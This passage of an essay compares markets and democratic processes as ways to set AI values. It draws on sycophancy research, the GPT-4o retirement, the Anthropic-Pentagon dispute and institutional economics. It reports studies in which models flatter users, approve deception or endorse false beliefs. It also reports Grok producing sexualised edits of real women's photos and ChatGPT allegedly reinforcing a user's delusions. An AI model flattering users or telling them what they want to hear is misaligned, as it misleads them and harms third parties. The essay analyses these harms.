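Researchers have since tested whether sycophancy appeals to users more generally. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 leading models with people who judged the same actions. The models approved 49% more often, even when a user described deceiving someone or breaking the law. If people approved of 40 actions in 100, for example, the models would approve of about 60. The Decoder describes a case in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit was that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, but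 GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. A single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Participants still trusted such models more, and Cheng and colleagues point out that this gives companies an incentive to build them.

In three experiments with 3,285 participants, Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that people also preferred chatbots that agreed with their politics to chatbots that challenged them. Participants thought the chatbots that agreed with them were unbiased and the ones that challenged them were highly biased. After short conversations with the agreeable chatbots, their opinions became more extreme and more certain. A company that trained its model to be even-handed might therefore lose customers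 who thought the model was biased.

In a 2025 experiment with 224 participants, however, Yuan Sun and Ting Wang found that a chatbot that both complimented users and changed its position to match theirs seemed less authentic and earned less trust. People may dislike flattery once they notice it. All these experiments are also short, and a person who enjoys one flattering conversation might tire of the flattery after many.

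Independent tests, such as the comparison of 11 models, could help customers who want frankness. But switching models has limited benefit, because even the least sycophantic model in that comparison approved far more often than people did. Until some company offers a franker model, the customer's best option is to ask for criticism in her instructions.

### The model that customers wanted back

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older model from ChatGPT. Many users objected, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o, at first only for paying subscribers. It also said that it was making GPT-5 warmer and friendlier, and that its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

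*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) studied the protest through 61,846 X posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. An AI model sorted the posts by topic and stated reason. Among the 22,879 posts that gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship with the model, 31% mentioned its style or answer quality, and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent alternative. The hashtag selects for committed supporters, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary users.

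Only 6,270 accounts wrote those posts. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, so the protesters were about one user in 80,000. They would have had no chance in a vote, but the market served them anyway. They resembled one of Olson's small groups with a lot at stake, except that a lobby often wins by making everyone else worse off, and restoring GPT-4o as an option took almost nothing from people who preferred GPT-5.

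Customers only partly got their way. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model, regardless of which one the user had selected. OpenAI had safety reasons for this, but a user who had chosen GPT-4o for its warmth could lose that warmth in the conversations where she most wanted it.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 after about two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that is still probably several hundred thousand people. Posting peaked around the time of the retirement, and this time the company didn't reverse its decision. If one shop stops selling a popular tie, another can have it copied. But only OpenAI has the trained model, so no rival could offer GPT-4o to the people who missed it.

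Whether OpenAI should have kept the model is harder to say. In 2025 Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues trained five language models to be warmer and found that their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks such as giving medical advice and resisting conspiracy theories. The warmer models were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad. Some protesters might have accepted less accuracy for more warmth, but they couldn't make that choice knowingly from a menu that only lists models by name. The old objection that producers shape the wants they satisfy also seems to have some force when a product is good at winning affection.

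### How easily can customers leave?

According to Zou, ChatGPT is the main assistant for 58% of American users, Google's Gemini for 25%, Claude for 7%, Microsoft's Copilot for 4% and Grok for about 2%. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. These shares give about 4,100. Under the US government's 2023 merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The comparison is rough because the shares are based on users instead of revenue and leave out much business use.

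Smaller companies can do well in a niche. Claude is the main assistant for 33% of users' coding tasks, close to ChatGPT's 39%. But variety in skills seems easier to find than variety in values. Elon Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, but few people have made it their main assistant. That may be because demand for different politics is weak, or because people care more about the quality of answers.

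Many users already have an alternative to their main assistant. Four in five of the users Zou surveyed had tried a second assistant, and 43% used different assistants for different kinds of task. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of a smaller and more tech-savvy group, found that 170 active users used an average of 2.83 platforms each and inferred that switching costs were low. But someone who uses Claude for code may still find it hard to leave ChatGPT if it has two years of her personal history.

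Suppose it would take her three hours to move that history and get used to another chatbot. If her time is worth $30 an hour, the move costs $90. If she expects to keep the new chatbot for two years, moving is worthwhile only if the new chatbot is worth at least $3.75 a month more to her than the old one. Her current company can therefore make its model slightly worse for her without losing her. New customers don't face this cost, so competition for them partly protects her, as long as the company offers everyone the same model.

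Rivals have a reason to make switching easier. In early 2026, Anthropic released a feature that imports a user's memories from another chatbot. If it cut the move to ten minutes, the new chatbot would need to be worth only about 21 cents a month more to justify switching. Switching may be harder for business customers, because they have to rebuild and retest products that depend on one model. An essay published by the R Street Institute claims that such customers all complain of high switching costs, but gives no figures.

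A customer can also stay and change the settings, within the limits the company allows, but people tend to keep defaults even when changing them is easy. In a 2001 study of a large American company, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that 86% of new employees joined the pension plan when enrolment was automatic, compared with 49% of those hired slightly earlier, who had to sign up. If chatbot users are similar, the company's default settings will determine how the model treats most of them.

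Reputation could in principle guide people to the company with the best values. Among respondents who ranked both, 59% placed Claude above ChatGPT for trustworthiness, and Claude's users trusted it much more than non-users did. Zou suggests that this trust comes from experience, but people who already trusted Claude may also have been more likely to choose it. And since sycophantic models earn more trust in experiments, a high trust ranking can't show that a model is honest.

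### The Pentagon as a customer

Large customers can ask for much more than a change of tone. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department and was the first leading developer to put models on the government's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

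The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", Common Dreams reported. His position has some democratic appeal, since the department answers to an elected president and Anthropic doesn't. But "all lawful purposes" leaves every limit to existing law, and Congress has passed no statute on AI in surveillance or weapons that would settle this dispute. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, replied that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he would not drop the two limits.

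On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic, and hours later OpenAI announced its own deal with the Defense Department. Accounts of that deal differ. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that the department had agreed to limits similar to Anthropic's. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI and xAI had given in to the department's demands.

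On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The department then ordered Claude removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for it. An ordinary dissatisfied customer can buy from someone else, but it can't forbid other businesses to buy from the same company. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, which usually favours free markets, praised Anthropic for standing up to the government, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

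Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation. She noted that the department had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a risk, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that motives were irrelevant under this statute, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It found that Anthropic had "manipulated" the product, in the statute's sense, by training Claude to refuse certain tasks.

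On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

The appeals court's reasoning could reduce the variety of values that AI developers offer. Every developer trains its models to refuse some things, and under this ruling a refusal that the department dislikes can put a supplier at risk. Seventeen former national security officials made this argument in a brief supporting Anthropic (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The ruling doesn't stop Anthropic from selling Claude to the public, or bar it from the whole federal government. But a contractor may not want to use one model for military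 work and another for everything else. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns contractors that rely on Claude about legal risk and disruption.

### Did consumers act on their values?

The dispute gave ordinary customers a clear chance to reward one company and punish another. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, tracked their response using estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, nearly four times as many Americans uninstalled ChatGPT's app as on the day before, and one-star reviews rose almost ninefold. Claude's US downloads grew by 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, and on 2 March they exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time.

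Use changed much less. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on Saturday, but the weekend may have caused some of that drop, and Lee put the number of users only 2% below the previous week's. Worldwide, ChatGPT's daily users rose by 3% on Monday. A fourfold increase in uninstalls can still involve a small share of users. If one user in 1,000 normally removes the app each day, four in 1,000 would have done so that Saturday. ChatGPT's mobile audience was also about 60 times the size of Claude's, so a large gain for Anthropic could be a minor loss for OpenAI.

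Some of Claude's new users may have been curious about an app in the news. Claude had already climbed more than 100 places in Apple's US rankings over the previous month. Deleting a free app also takes little effort, so it may resemble an expressive vote more than a costly purchase. Subscriptions are better evidence, and Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose by 28% and then 25% on those two days.

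Lee's data end on 3 March. Zou's June survey still found ChatGPT far ahead, but without a comparable survey from before the dispute, it can't show how many people switched and did not switch back. The evidence suggests only that some customers will act on a company's values when the dispute is simple, the news covers it heavily and an alternative is easy to switch to, and most decisions about AI values meet none of these conditions.

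### People who are not the customer

The person who pays for a model is often not the person who uses it. Only 28% of paid Copilot plans are personal, according to Zou, and employers or schools provide the rest. An employee who finds Copilot too cautious can complain to her manager, but she can't switch the company to another product. Buyers and users are even further apart when a business provides a chatbot for the public. A landlord might want one that collects rent and never mentions tenants' rights, and his tenants can't easily move to get a better one.

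Business buyers also discipline the market in some ways that consumers don't. A software company loses money if a model praises its bad code, so it has a reason to pay for frankness. The law can also hold a business responsible for what its chatbot tells people. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's information.

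Some of the people an AI affects neither buy nor use it. The Americans a surveillance system would watch are not parties to the contract for it. When a sycophantic model tells a man he was right in a quarrel with a friend, the friend may not get an apology. Suppose the flattering answer is worth $1 more to the man than a frank one and costs his friend $3. The company gains a little by flattering him, and the friend has no way to offer it more for a frank answer.

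Choice between suppliers does not solve this problem. Users can avoid a bad model by switching to a good one, but this doesn't protect other people unless every available model refuses to do the harm. Around the beginning of 2026, users of Grok had it alter photographs of real women to show them nearly undressed. Other chatbots' refusals did not protect those women. xAI first restricted the feature on X to paying subscribers, and it blocked such edits of real people only after governments had opened investigations or cut off access to Grok. Bad publicity may have contributed, but it is hard to credit the market with the correction because paying customers were the last to keep the feature.

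Liability can make a company count harm to outsiders among its costs. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI and claimed that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. A court would have to decide how much the chatbot contributed to her death, which is difficult when someone was already ill.

Suppose a change to a model would cost $10 million and prevent $100 million of harm to other people. If victims recover one dollar in 20 of their losses, the company expects to pay $5 million and saves money by not making the change. If they recover one dollar in five, it expects to pay $20 million and makes the change. For most everyday effects of AI values, victims probably recover almost nothing, since nobody can sue over something like not receiving an apology. Where damages are likely, companies may become too cautious instead. For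 example, a company would pay for every serious mistake in a model's legal advice but receive only a small part of what good advice is worth to a tenant facing eviction.

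## Do critics of consumer choice compare real markets with an ideal democracy?

The market's failures justify having a democratic process set AI values instead only if that process would do better in practice. Two economists had a similar dispute in the 1960s about who should pay for inventions.

### Demsetz against Arrow

Kenneth Arrow, who proved the theorem on voting, argued in 1962 that private companies would invest too little in invention, partly because inventors could not pass the risk of failure on to people more willing to bear it. He concluded that the best allocation would require the government, or another body "not governed by profit-and-loss criteria", to finance research.

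Harold Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, objected that Arrow had studied how well the market performs but had only assumed how well government would. He called this the "nirvana approach" because it compares an existing institution with an ideal one. He instead compared real institutions with each other. In a passage that Conversable Economist quotes, he allowed analysts to use an ideal as a yardstick as long as they measure every practical option against it. Suppose an ideal way of setting AI values would score 100 and the market scores 60. The 40-point gap is no reason to prefer a legislature, which might score 75 or 45.

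Demsetz named three errors common among people who use the nirvana approach, including the belief that the grass is always greener on the other side. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential UCLA School of Economics*, a sympathetic account from a pro-market think tank, compares Arrow to a skating judge who watches one contestant and gives the prize to the other. Arrow discussed some problems with government funding at the end of his paper, but Demsetz complained that they did not lead him to reconsider his verdict on the market.

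The "free lunch" error is to call a shortfall wasteful without counting the cost of removing it. Arrow had pointed out that inventors could have shed risk through contracts that paid out only if a particular event occurred, but the economy lacked markets for them. Demsetz replied that setting up such markets might cost more than they were worth. Mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because it is too expensive to dig up, and nobody calls that inefficient. Similarly, leaving a version of a chatbot unmade disappoints its few supporters, but it isn't wasteful if making it would cost more than they would pay.

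The third error is to suppose that people could be different. Insured people take less care, so insurers refuse to cover some risks. The problem would disappear if everyone stayed careful. Demsetz added that officials have the same weaknesses as everyone else. He thought the postal service could be better, but that politicians held back improvements because laying off postal workers might lose them votes. A plan for voters to set AI values makes this error if it works only when millions of people read model specifications.

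However, the free lunch argument can justify too much. Demsetz only supposed that the missing contracts would cost more than they were worth. The Fraser Institute goes further and calls their absence a "market success". It also suggests that the opening of an options exchange in Chicago in 1973 would have strengthened Demsetz's case. But the exchange could equally be evidence that a worthwhile market had been missing four years earlier. If whatever exists must be worth its cost, every surviving regulation is also efficient, which few admirers of Demsetz would accept.

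### The charge in three premises

Critics of consumer sovereignty face a version of Demsetz's charge:

1. They recommend that democratic processes, not buyers, should set AI values.
2. They support this by comparing markets as they are with democracy as it ought to be.
3. A recommendation to replace one institution with another is justified only if the new one would produce better results.

If all three premises are true, the critics have not justified their recommendation. The recommendation might still be right, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion and the charge does not show that markets do better.

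A critic can deny any of the premises. Depending on what she wrote, she can say that she was describing a standard and not recommending an institution, that she did count democracy's failures, or that results are not all that matters.

### What the critics recommend

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein contrasted consumer sovereignty with political sovereignty in *Republic.com* (2001), a book about the internet. Nagel explains in *Information Cocoons* that consumer sovereignty protects each person's right to say and hear what she wants. Political sovereignty requires a public forum where citizens also meet views they did not choose, so that they can argue and reach decisions together. Sunstein worried that people who filter everything they read would lose this forum. A chatbot that adapts to each user's politics could have the same effect.

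This is an ideal of democracy, but Sunstein's proposals are modest. He suggested that political websites link to their opponents, preferably voluntarily, and that the government subsidise sites for public debate. He said only that it "might also be worthwhile to consider" a law on links. The media critic Jay Rosen, in *Democratic Time*, agreed that the two kinds of sovereignty compete, but pointed out that foundations, judges and journalists can also strengthen the public forum. This adds an option to the comparison, since a foundation could fund a frank and even-handed chatbot without any new law.

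In *Television and the Public Interest*, Sunstein (2000) recommended disclosure requirements, economic incentives and a voluntary industry code instead of detailed commands. One incentive would let a broadcaster pay another station to show public-interest programmes on its behalf. He also described some failures of regulation. Guidance from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, had often been little more than a plea. Congress had required stations to sell airtime to candidates at their lowest rates, which he attributed to "the obvious self-interest of law makers". Premise 2, that critics compare real markets with an ideal democracy, is therefore mostly false of this article.

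Sunstein's diagnosis is more open to Demsetz's objection than his remedies are. His list of public concerns about television includes programmes that are too alike and programmes so varied that viewers no longer share anything. A critic who used the whole list as a standard could fault almost any market. So could a critic who blamed AI companies both for giving everyone the same values and for letting users choose their own.

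The FCC's record gives more cause for doubt. Its fairness doctrine required broadcasters to cover public issues and air opposing views. Nagel claims that networks responded by avoiding controversy, so the rule made programmes duller instead of more diverse. Similarly, a law requiring a counterargument in every political essay an AI writes might lead AI companies to make their models refuse to write political essays. Yoo (2005), in *Architectural Censorship and the FCC*, describes the commission as hostile to pay television and criticises its long campaign to make cable operators carry local broadcast stations for free. Nagel gives no figures, and Yoo was writing for a magazine of the Cato Institute, so these cases show how such rules can backfire but not how often.

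The philosopher Iason Gabriel criticizes imposing values on people, and he works at Google DeepMind, a company that has to choose values for its AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argued that the main task is to find fair principles for AI, which people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than true ones. He considered three ways to find them. People might already agree on something like human rights, they might choose principles without knowing their own position in society, or they might combine their views through a voting method, the only one of the three that requires an actual vote.

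Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling later warned, in a sentence that Steingrüber and Baum quote, that aligning AI with a single moral scheme could lead to "unjust value imposition or even domination". In *A Matter of Principle?*, a presentation of their joint work at Oxford, Gabriel (2025) proposed that developers align AI with principles that come from fair processes. Gabriel and Keeling compare this proposal with two other ideas about alignment, not democracy with a market. The other ideas are that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. In the presentation's abstract, they object that neither idea takes seriously the need to justify an AI system to the people it affects.

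Premise 1, that the critics recommend an institution, therefore does not fit this argument well. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which Gabriel and Keeling wrote with many co-authors, comes closer to a recommendation. It favours principles that come from fair social deliberation and expresses "hope" that fairer and more participatory processes can be developed, which implies that they do not yet exist. Anyone who cites this work in support of a particular AI law still has to show that the law would come from a fair process.

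Steingrüber and Baum say that supporters of democratic alignment must show that the benefits they advertise are "actually achievable". They mention cases where people seem to vote against their own interests, and point out that if crowds are wise, a crowd of experts might be wiser. They do not idealise democracy, though they compare it with rule by experts rather than with the market.

Steingrüber and Baum may idealise the market instead when they suggest that a supply of differently aligned AIs could prevent coercion. Somebody would have to pay for those models, including unpopular ones, and a competition authority would probably have to stop companies from merging or copying one another's values. They do not estimate these costs, so they risk the free lunch error here. The omission is easier to forgive because they present the idea as a possibility and leave the design of a mixed system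 to future research.

Some critics of markets expect just as little of governments. Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that competition for profit is driving companies to build AI systems that no existing legal or political institution can hold to account. He thinks democracies and authoritarian states are both vulnerable, partly because companies can move across borders more easily than law enforcement can, and because governments that buy AI for surveillance may not want the public to know how it works.

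Veitch clearly doesn't think legislatures would do better than markets. But he goes too far if his claim covers today's chatbots. xAI blocked sexualised edits of real people's photographs after governments intervened, and California has passed a law on how chatbots talk to children. His argument is more plausible for autonomous systems that run on computers nobody in particular controls. Even if every institution fails there, some may fail less than others, and a critic who wants to choose between them has to say which would fail least.

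None of these writers fits all three premises. The charge applies better to shorter arguments, such as the warning by Huang, Papyshev and Wong about AI that serves particular groups. Such groups also have disproportionate influence over legislatures, so the warning can't support a change of institution without comparing markets with legislatures.

### Can an ideal guide reform?

In *Utopophobia* (2020), the philosopher David Estlund argued that a standard of justice is not false just because people are unlikely to meet it. If a father could treat his children fairly but never will, he still ought to. Likewise, a society might owe everyone a fair say over AI values even if no legislature is likely to provide one. Estlund can accept everything Demsetz said about human weakness, because he is not predicting what people will do. On this view, premise 1 is false, because a standard is not a recommendation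 to adopt an institution.

Standards like Gabriel's can also reveal faults that a comparison of existing institutions might miss. If everyone an AI affects should have a say, then a market that counts only buyers is inadequate, and so is OpenAI's survey, which included only people who could read English.

But an ideal is a poor guide to what to change next. Estlund himself warned against assuming that a society improves whenever it moves closer to an ideal. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster argued similarly in 1956 that if one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting the others may make things worse.

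Suppose the ideal process, with a public vote, well-informed voters and strong protection for unpopular views, would score 100, and the present market scores 60. Holding the vote without the other two might score only 45, because uninformed voters could ban essays they misunderstand, even though it would look more like the ideal than the market does. A reformer deciding whether to hold the vote first or protect unpopular views first has to predict the effect of each change, which is the comparison Demsetz asked for.

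### Does legitimacy outweigh results?

Another reply is to deny premise 3, that only better results can justify changing institutions. A wise dictator might choose better laws than a parliament, but his subjects could still object that he had no right to rule them. On this view, a company that trains good values into a chatbot has the same problem, because nobody authorised it to make decisions for everyone else.

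According to Steingrüber and Baum, anyone making this argument would have to show that an AI's values can coerce people, that this coercion is unjustified, that a democratic process could justify it, and that expert rule could not prevent it. To use the argument against consumer choice, a critic would have to replace the last claim with the claim that markets could not prevent the coercion. That would be false for a user who can easily switch models, but more plausible for a tenant whose landlord's chatbot is the only way to report a broken boiler.

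Uncertainty about morality makes the argument more attractive. If people knew which values were right, a company could justify its choices by showing that they were correct. Because reasonable people disagree, supporters of democracy hope that a fair procedure can provide a justification that moral theory cannot. Steingrüber and Baum reply that the procedure also needs a justification, and that without one its results are unjustified too. Someone has to decide that all votes count equally or that deliberation should include everyone, and some people affected may reject those rules.

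Public choice critics reply that a process captured by lobbyists does not express the public's will, so it may not be legitimate either. If a lawyers' association quietly writes the rule that stops a chatbot from drafting eviction defences, a tenant facing eviction has little reason to accept the chatbot's refusal as her community's decision.

Ignorance may also undermine legitimacy. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund argued that democratic decisions have authority partly because the process tends to do better than chance. He thought a fair procedure was not enough, because tossing a coin is also fair. If voters' errors about chatbots mostly run in the same direction, a vote on some questions could do worse than a coin toss.

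Suppose the market's results score 60 and a legislature's score 50, but a citizen thinks that a legitimate process is worth 15 points in itself and that the market has no legitimacy. If she is sure the legislature is legitimate, she prefers it by 65 to 60. If there is a chance c that capture or ignorance has destroyed its legitimacy, its expected score is 50 + 15(1 − c), and she should prefer it only if c is below one third. Some philosophers would refuse to trade any amount of legitimacy for better results, but they would still have to ask whether a particular process is legitimate.

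A defender of democracy can answer that capture is usually partial and that voters can remove legislators who give in to it, whereas ChatGPT's users cannot vote out OpenAI's board. That power helps only if voters notice the capture.

Legitimacy can also favour the market. Nagel's main objection to Sunstein is that freedom to read and hear what one wants belongs to the individual, as "something the collective will has no right of control over". If he is right, even a well-informed and honest majority has no authority to stop a resident from getting a private essay against tall buildings. His argument is much weaker when a model's behaviour harms someone else, as altered photographs do. And if votes must be informed to confer legitimacy, purchases presumably must be too. A user who pays for a chatbot without knowing that a business has changed its politics has not consented to the change.

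### The charge in reverse

Public choice critics would make the reverse mistake if they compared real politics with an ideal market and therefore recommended leaving AI values to buyers. The ideal market would have well-informed customers, easy switching and no harm to outsiders. Munger's claim that badly informed consumers harm only themselves is true in that market but not in the real one.

Demsetz himself may have made the mistake. Daniel Cole's *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* (2013) examines an article on property rights that Demsetz published two years before he criticised Arrow. To explain why private property emerges, Demsetz discussed an Indigenous people in Canada who hunted animals for fur. When anyone can hunt anywhere, each hunter has too little reason to leave animals for the others. The hunters could agree on limits, but Demsetz assumed that everyone would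 have to consent, so a few could hold out for a better deal. He concluded that private ownership was the better solution.

Cole objects that Demsetz counted the cost of regulating shared land but not the cost of dividing it. People who could block a limit on hunting could presumably also block a division of the hunting grounds. Cole adds that private ownership may still have been better, but that Demsetz had not shown it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented communities that had managed shared pastures and irrigation systems for centuries without dividing them or handing them to the state, so Demsetz had also left out a real alternative.

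A critic of AI regulation could repeat Demsetz's omission by counting the harm from capture but not the work and money needed to make the market function. Switching is easier if companies have to let users export their histories. Buyers learn more if someone pays for independent tests, and outsiders get compensation only if courts can award it. Some of this can happen voluntarily, as when Anthropic let users import memories from rival chatbots. The rest usually requires a legislature, an agency or a judge, and the same critic may have dismissed these institutions as captured or ignorant.

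Sunstein similarly argued that "deregulation" still leaves a market governed by legal rules, because markets depend on property and contract law. For AI, those rules include copyright, which affects what a model can learn from, and liability, which affects what it refuses to do. Sunstein also criticised the economist Ronald Coase for treating consumer sovereignty as obviously the right ideal for broadcasting, without defending it. A public choice critic who judges every institution by how well it satisfies buyers is using a standard that is likely to favour the market.

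Not every economist who doubts politics compares real democracy with an ideal market. Buchanan and Tullock weighed the drawbacks of collective decisions against the harm people do one another when they act alone. Coase wrote in 1964 that "we are choosing between social arrangements which are all more or less failures". Public choice writers who remember this have a good answer when accused of idealizing markets, but they also can't assume that a failure of politics is a reason to choose the market.

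### Who can take part, and at what cost?

The legal scholar Neil Komesar developed Coase's point into a method in *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994). Cole describes the trap Komesar wanted to avoid, in which people respond to market failures by calling for government and to government failures by calling for markets, without comparing the two.

Komesar compared institutions by asking who can take part in each one and how much time and money it takes. People take part in a market by buying, in politics by voting or lobbying, and in the courts by suing. In each case they weigh their stakes against the time and money needed to learn about the problem and organise with others. An institution tends to neglect people whose stakes are too small to justify taking part.

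Suppose a landlord owes each of 10,000 tenants a $200 refund, and the landlord's chatbot never mentions it. The market does not help, because the landlord chose the chatbot and moving house costs far more than $200. Politics does not help much either, because each tenant would rather let the others pay for a lobbyist. A tenant who sues alone might spend $5,000 to recover $200.

But if the law lets one lawyer sue for all of them and keep a quarter of the $2 million, she earns $500,000 if she wins. With a 50% chance of success and costs of $150,000, her expected profit is $100,000, so she takes the case. The courts therefore do best, even though they were useless to each tenant suing alone.

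Now suppose the chatbot mentions the refund to most tenants but steers some away from it in ways that only an expensive study of the model could reveal. If the study adds $200,000 to the lawyer's costs, she can expect to lose $100,000, so she turns the case down. The same subtlety makes it harder for tenants to complain, for reporters to explain the problem and for legislators to write a rule. Komesar observed that institutions tend to "fail together", and hidden faults in AI models seem likely to cause this. If they do, showing that one institution handles them badly is very weak evidence that another would do better.

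Institutions also have limited capacity. The legal scholar Richard Epstein wanted courts to order compensation far more often when regulation reduces the value of property. Komesar replied that this would require expanding the judiciary so much that its character would change, and that property owners might be better off living with the legislature's mistakes. Courts would face a similar problem if they became the main place to dispute AI values. If one in 10,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025 had sued over an answer, there would have been 50,000 cases about a single product.

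Komesar also thought that Epstein had misidentified the political failure. Epstein feared that majorities would exploit property owners, but Komesar thought that small, organised groups caused most of the owners' losses. These two problems call for different remedies when setting AI values. A supermajority rule may protect an unpopular essay from a hostile majority, but it does little to stop a professional association from getting an exemption into a bill that few others read.

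Cole asks anyone who compares institutions to state the criteria in advance. The table below uses five criteria, based on the obstacles to taking part and the consequences of a wrong decision. The entries describe tendencies in democratic countries, and individual issues may be exceptions.

| | Legislation | Agencies | Citizen panels | Markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is informed?** | Lobbyists and a few legislators. Most voters have little reason to learn. | Specialist staff, who often depend on companies for information. | Members, after a briefing whose content the organisers choose. | Companies. Buyers notice obvious faults but miss rare or hidden ones. |
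| **Who is organised?** | Companies, professions and campaign groups. The public has more influence after a scandal. | Mostly the same groups, with fewer people watching. | Organisers and expert witnesses. Members are hard to lobby. | Companies and large customers, and occasionally a committed group of users. |
| **Who can leave?** | Almost nobody, except by moving to another state or country. | Almost nobody, though companies could switch between competing private regulators. | Companies can ignore advice. Nobody can easily escape a binding decision. | Users with a good alternative, but not employees or tenants whose chatbot someone else chose. |
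| **Who bears the harm?** | Everyone the law covers, especially people with unpopular views, and anyone a weak law fails to protect. | Users who lose a useful service, or the public if the rules are too weak. | The public, if the decision is binding. Members bear only a small part. | Users, and outsiders who never agreed to the product. |
| **How are errors corrected?** | By amendment, elections or the courts, often over years. | By new rules, lawsuits or the legislature, usually over months or years. | By another panel, if someone convenes one, or by the body that receives the advice. | Within days if users notice and object. Slowly or never if users like the fault or others bear the harm, unless the law intervenes. |
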